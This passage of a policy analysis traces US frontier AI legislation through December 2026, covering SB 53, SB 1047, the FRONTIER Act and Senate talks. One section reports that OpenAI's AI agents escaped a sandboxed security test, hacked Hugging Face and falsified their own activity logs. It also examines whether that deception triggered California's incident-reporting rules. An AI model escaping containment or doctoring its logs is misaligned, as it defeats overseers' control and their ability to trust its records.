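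A company could obey both laws by meeting the shorter deadline and publishing the extra report. The added paperwork and multiple regulators would be a burden, but the company would not need to build a separate model for each state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Before she signed, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had suggested that aligned laws in two large states might also be harder for the federal government to preempt.

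A third state could still add stricter requirements. Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois lawmakers were considering a frontier bill with yearly outside audits, which would go beyond SB 53. In September 2026 the politicians behind these bills, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, jointly called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such coordination makes directly contradictory laws less likely, but it does not bind their legislatures.

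The debate over costs has relied more on argument than on measurement. The trade groups wrote of "significant costs" but gave no figure in the passages the committee quotes. Bommasani and colleagues expected disclosure to cost little, because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Anthropic made a similar point about its own practices, but a large company that already complies is a poor guide to what a new entrant will pay. Opponents of SB 1047, a much heavier bill, had predicted that companies would leave the state. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco in July 2026, though one company staying for seven months is weak evidence.

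### The first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model. OpenAI denied it. Before SB 53, such an accusation would mainly have been embarrassing, but a company that breaks its published framework can now be fined.

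Outsiders cannot easily tell how well companies are complying. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state does not have to begin publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

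That hearing followed the law's first serious test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its internal security tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Most of the definition supports him. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, usually death or injury. The fourth is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes such deception only during a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion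 when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

In late August the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. This looks very much like deceiving the developer, so there is a reasonable argument that OpenAI should have reported the incident, though the state would also have had to accept that the behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Snow had testified before METR's report came out, but his office took a similar position in September, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

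Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Even if the hack did not meet the threshold for reporting, OpenAI could still have violated SB 53, which required the company to follow its own framework, including the parts on internal use.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was comparing it unfavourably with SB 1047, which he told Mission Local would have covered the incident. He is probably right about the reporting, because SB 1047 would have required a report of any incident in which a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of controls, demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

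It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack, because its ban on using dangerous models exempted reasonable evaluation. Calvin argued that its mandatory audits would have helped. METR and its partner Redwood Research had access only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a right to see the unredacted material needed for the audit.

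In August, OpenAI asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Two years earlier, it had told Wiener that frontier rules belonged at the federal level. Newsom's office answered critics of the veto by pointing to SB 53, which it said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's yearly review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take that up on its own initiative.

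Mission Local also asked the members of Congress who had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047 whether they had changed their minds. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing the bill. Khanna had objected to the bill's design in 2024, but now said "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level".

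## What Congress did on frontier AI from 2024 to December 2026

The task force that Pelosi cited against SB 1047 was then six months old. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had set it up in February 2024 with 12 members from each party. It published its findings on 17 December that year, eleven weeks after Newsom vetoed the bill.

The *Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to national defence, but it did not propose safety duties like those in SB 1047 for frontier developers. The task force preferred to regulate AI sector by sector, through existing agencies and in small steps. It wanted the government to keep working on technical standards and ways to test models. It also found little evidence so far for restricting open models, which supported one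 of Zoe Lofgren's objections to the California bill.

The task force was just as cautious about preemption. It said Congress could set a floor, a ceiling or a mix of the two, and it recommended a study of the state and federal rules that already applied to AI. It did not recommend overriding state laws or propose a federal substitute for SB 1047.

### The bills of 2024

Congress considered frontier AI bills in 2024, but most would have required little of developers. The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Maria Cantwell and the Indiana Republican Todd Young, would have given the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute tested models with their developers' agreement, and the bill could have kept it running under a later president. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 31 July, about two weeks before Pelosi's statement. In September the House Science Committee approved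 a similar bill from Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican co-chair.

On the same day in July, the Senate committee approved a bill from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would have required companies that used AI systems for certain critical purposes to certify that those systems met federal standards. The requirement depended on how a company used a system rather than how powerful the underlying model was.

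The federal bill closest to SB 1047 was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced on 19 December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the largest models' safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Romney was about to retire, and all four bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

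### Was it reasonable to expect a federal law?

Pelosi was accurate in saying that Congress was at work on AI and had yet to decide "if" it should legislate. An observer in August 2024 could also reasonably have expected Congress to pass something on AI, because the bill to support the Safety Institute had sponsors from both parties, committee approval and OpenAI's backing.

It was much less reasonable to expect binding rules for frontier developers. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had asked California to defer to the federal effort, which made sense only if that effort was likely to produce comparable protection. Most of the bills that had advanced furthest relied on voluntary measures or covered other matters. The 2022 privacy bill had also cleared its committee easily and then failed, which was reason to doubt that a committee vote would lead to a law.

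The change of government in January 2025 made federal rules even less likely. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. For the next year and a half, the White House and Republican leaders put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into writing federal ones.

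The members who opposed SB 1047 knew the 2024 election was close, and Republicans had promised in their July platform to repeal Biden's order. Asking California to wait for Washington therefore meant relying on an uncertain election result. Trump's victory does not fully explain what followed, because Congress let the Safety Institute bills lapse while Biden was still president and Democrats still controlled the Senate.

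Congress did pass one law on an AI harm, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the bill, and only two members of the House voted against it. The law does not regulate the safety of frontier models.

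### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had also served on the task force, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A discussion draft is bill text that members publish for comment before introducing it. The 269-page draft had titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trump had just signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

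The draft's frontier rules look much like SB 53. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required large developers to publish a similar safety framework, and it used California's thresholds for revenue and for the casualties and damage that count as catastrophic risk. Developers would also have had to explain how they responded to safety incidents and how they handled the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company.

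The draft was stricter than California's law in two ways. It would have required an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and its maximum fine was $1 million a day rather than $1 million per violation.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people used or deployed AI. Trahan's office said the bar would cover California's law on disclosing training data and part of its law on labelling AI content. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted, however, that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could have enforced the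 federal standards.

Like Pelosi, Trahan had signed the November 2025 letter against a moratorium. The two positions are partly compatible, because the draft, unlike the moratorium, paired its bar on state laws with federal duties. But the letter's signatories had also praised SB 53, and the draft would have taken over much of what that law regulates.

The House Democratic Commission on AI, a policy group within Trahan's own party, opposed the draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry groups too. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies.

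After the SB 1047 veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Pelosi and her colleagues to lead on a national law. The group later ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's preemption plan. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

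On frontier safety alone, the draft arguably met Steinhauser's test, since it included audits and higher fines than California's law. He also pointed to state laws on child safety and consumer protection, but those mostly concern how people use AI, which the draft left to the states. The draft's critics thought its bar on state laws would block more in practice than its sponsors intended. Carson's objection is harder to answer, because if developers created a new kind of danger in those three years, the states could not have legislated against it, and Congress has rarely updated a technology law that quickly.

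### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. With four co-sponsors, the bill had three backers from each party. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law, according to a press release published by Capitol Releases. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described the bar on state laws about AI development as lasting three years, so the sponsors may have changed which laws it covered but not its length.

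Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the revised bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, ARI, also thought it an improvement, but objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's SB 53 does give them one, so the details of the preemption clause matter a good deal to AI companies' employees there.

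One of the sponsors, Scott Peters of San Diego, had signed the 2024 letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement, Peters said he had backed the June draft to develop a better bill and now welcomed uniform national standards in place of a patchwork. Peters had therefore done what supporters of federal rules said in 2024 that Congress should do. But he and his colleagues introduced their bill almost two years after the veto, when California had already passed SB 53, a state law they could borrow from.

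House leaders sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action.

### The Senate talks

Meanwhile, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill in the Senate. Thune had become majority leader, and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee and had led the push for the 2025 moratorium. The three senators started from the bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in 2024, but the terms reported in September were much tougher.

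Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report on the Senate bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters's sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and one other person familiar with them. The senators had published no text, so these details are less certain than those of the House bill.

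Apart from the preemption, this is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because SB 1047 included a duty of care and a ban on unsafe releases. But SB 1047 let the developer make the first judgement about a release, whereas the Senate negotiators were discussing whether the government should be able to stop one.

They had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation.

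### Why neither bill passed before the election

Congress came under much greater pressure in September. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and on 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon caused widespread alarm when he publicly attacked AI companies for the risks they were taking. On 16 September ten House members, including Obernolte, Trahan and Ted Lieu, wrote that the House "could and should immediately take up legislation" on AI oversight, security and transparency to prevent worse incidents, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

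Speaker Johnson, who largely controlled what the House voted on, disagreed. He told reporters that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that America would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on developing AI. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate proposal was a general moratorium, so his second argument did not really apply to either. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

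Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. That set him against Johnson, but as minority leader he could not bring a bill to the floor, and his party was divided over this bill. Roll Call reported that the preemption clause had made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. In the Senate, Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of his negotiations. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, and called for independent testing and "real safeguards".

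Preemption is probably the hardest of these disputes to settle, because much of a federal law's appeal to companies and many Republicans comes from it. Without it, developers would have to obey the federal law as well as California's and New York's. But the more state law a bill displaces, the stronger its federal duties have to be to keep the support of Democrats such as Cantwell, and Johnson and Trump object to stronger duties.

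Congress also had very little time. The House planned to leave at the end of the week of 14 September and return in early November, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until the House passed AI safeguards. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. In the Senate's last week before the election, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

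Members had also spread their efforts over several competing bills. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" for powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a kill switch controlled by the companies, because he thought a broader bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably after it.

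By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled. Cruz said that he and Klobuchar still had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress. He said he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Congress does not appear to have passed a frontier safety law by 6 December 2026. The main uncertainty is the annual defence bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures at the end of the year. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, and there has been no sign that either the FRONTIER Act or the Senate proposal was part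 of a deal.

### Wiener's election and the next Congress

In November Wiener won the House seat that Pelosi was giving up after nearly 40 years. He narrowly beat Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor and fellow Democrat whom Pelosi had endorsed. Pelosi and Wiener had disagreed over SB 1047, but there is no evidence that AI policy was her reason for endorsing Chan. Pho (2026) reported during the campaign, in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, that both candidates wanted to rein in AI but disagreed about how.

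On 3 December, Wiener said that the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days, or by mid-April 2027. He called for "a real regulator" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wanted to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable versions of themselves, at least until strong guardrails existed. He also proposed capping the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, so that more would go to consumer products and safety research.

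This programme is far more ambitious than SB 1047, which set no limit on how much computing power a company could use. Wiener will be a new member of a 435-member House. The FRONTIER Act and every other unfinished bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Trump will still be president, and passing a law over his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

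Wiener's position on preemption will probably matter too. He opposed the 2025 moratorium and Trump's order against state AI laws, but he also told OpenAI in 2024 that Congress would ideally handle the subject. He could therefore consistently support a strong federal law, even one that displaced some state rules. If the FRONTIER Act returns in its current form, he will have to decide whether federal audits and a new office in the Commerce Department are worth giving up parts of SB 53.
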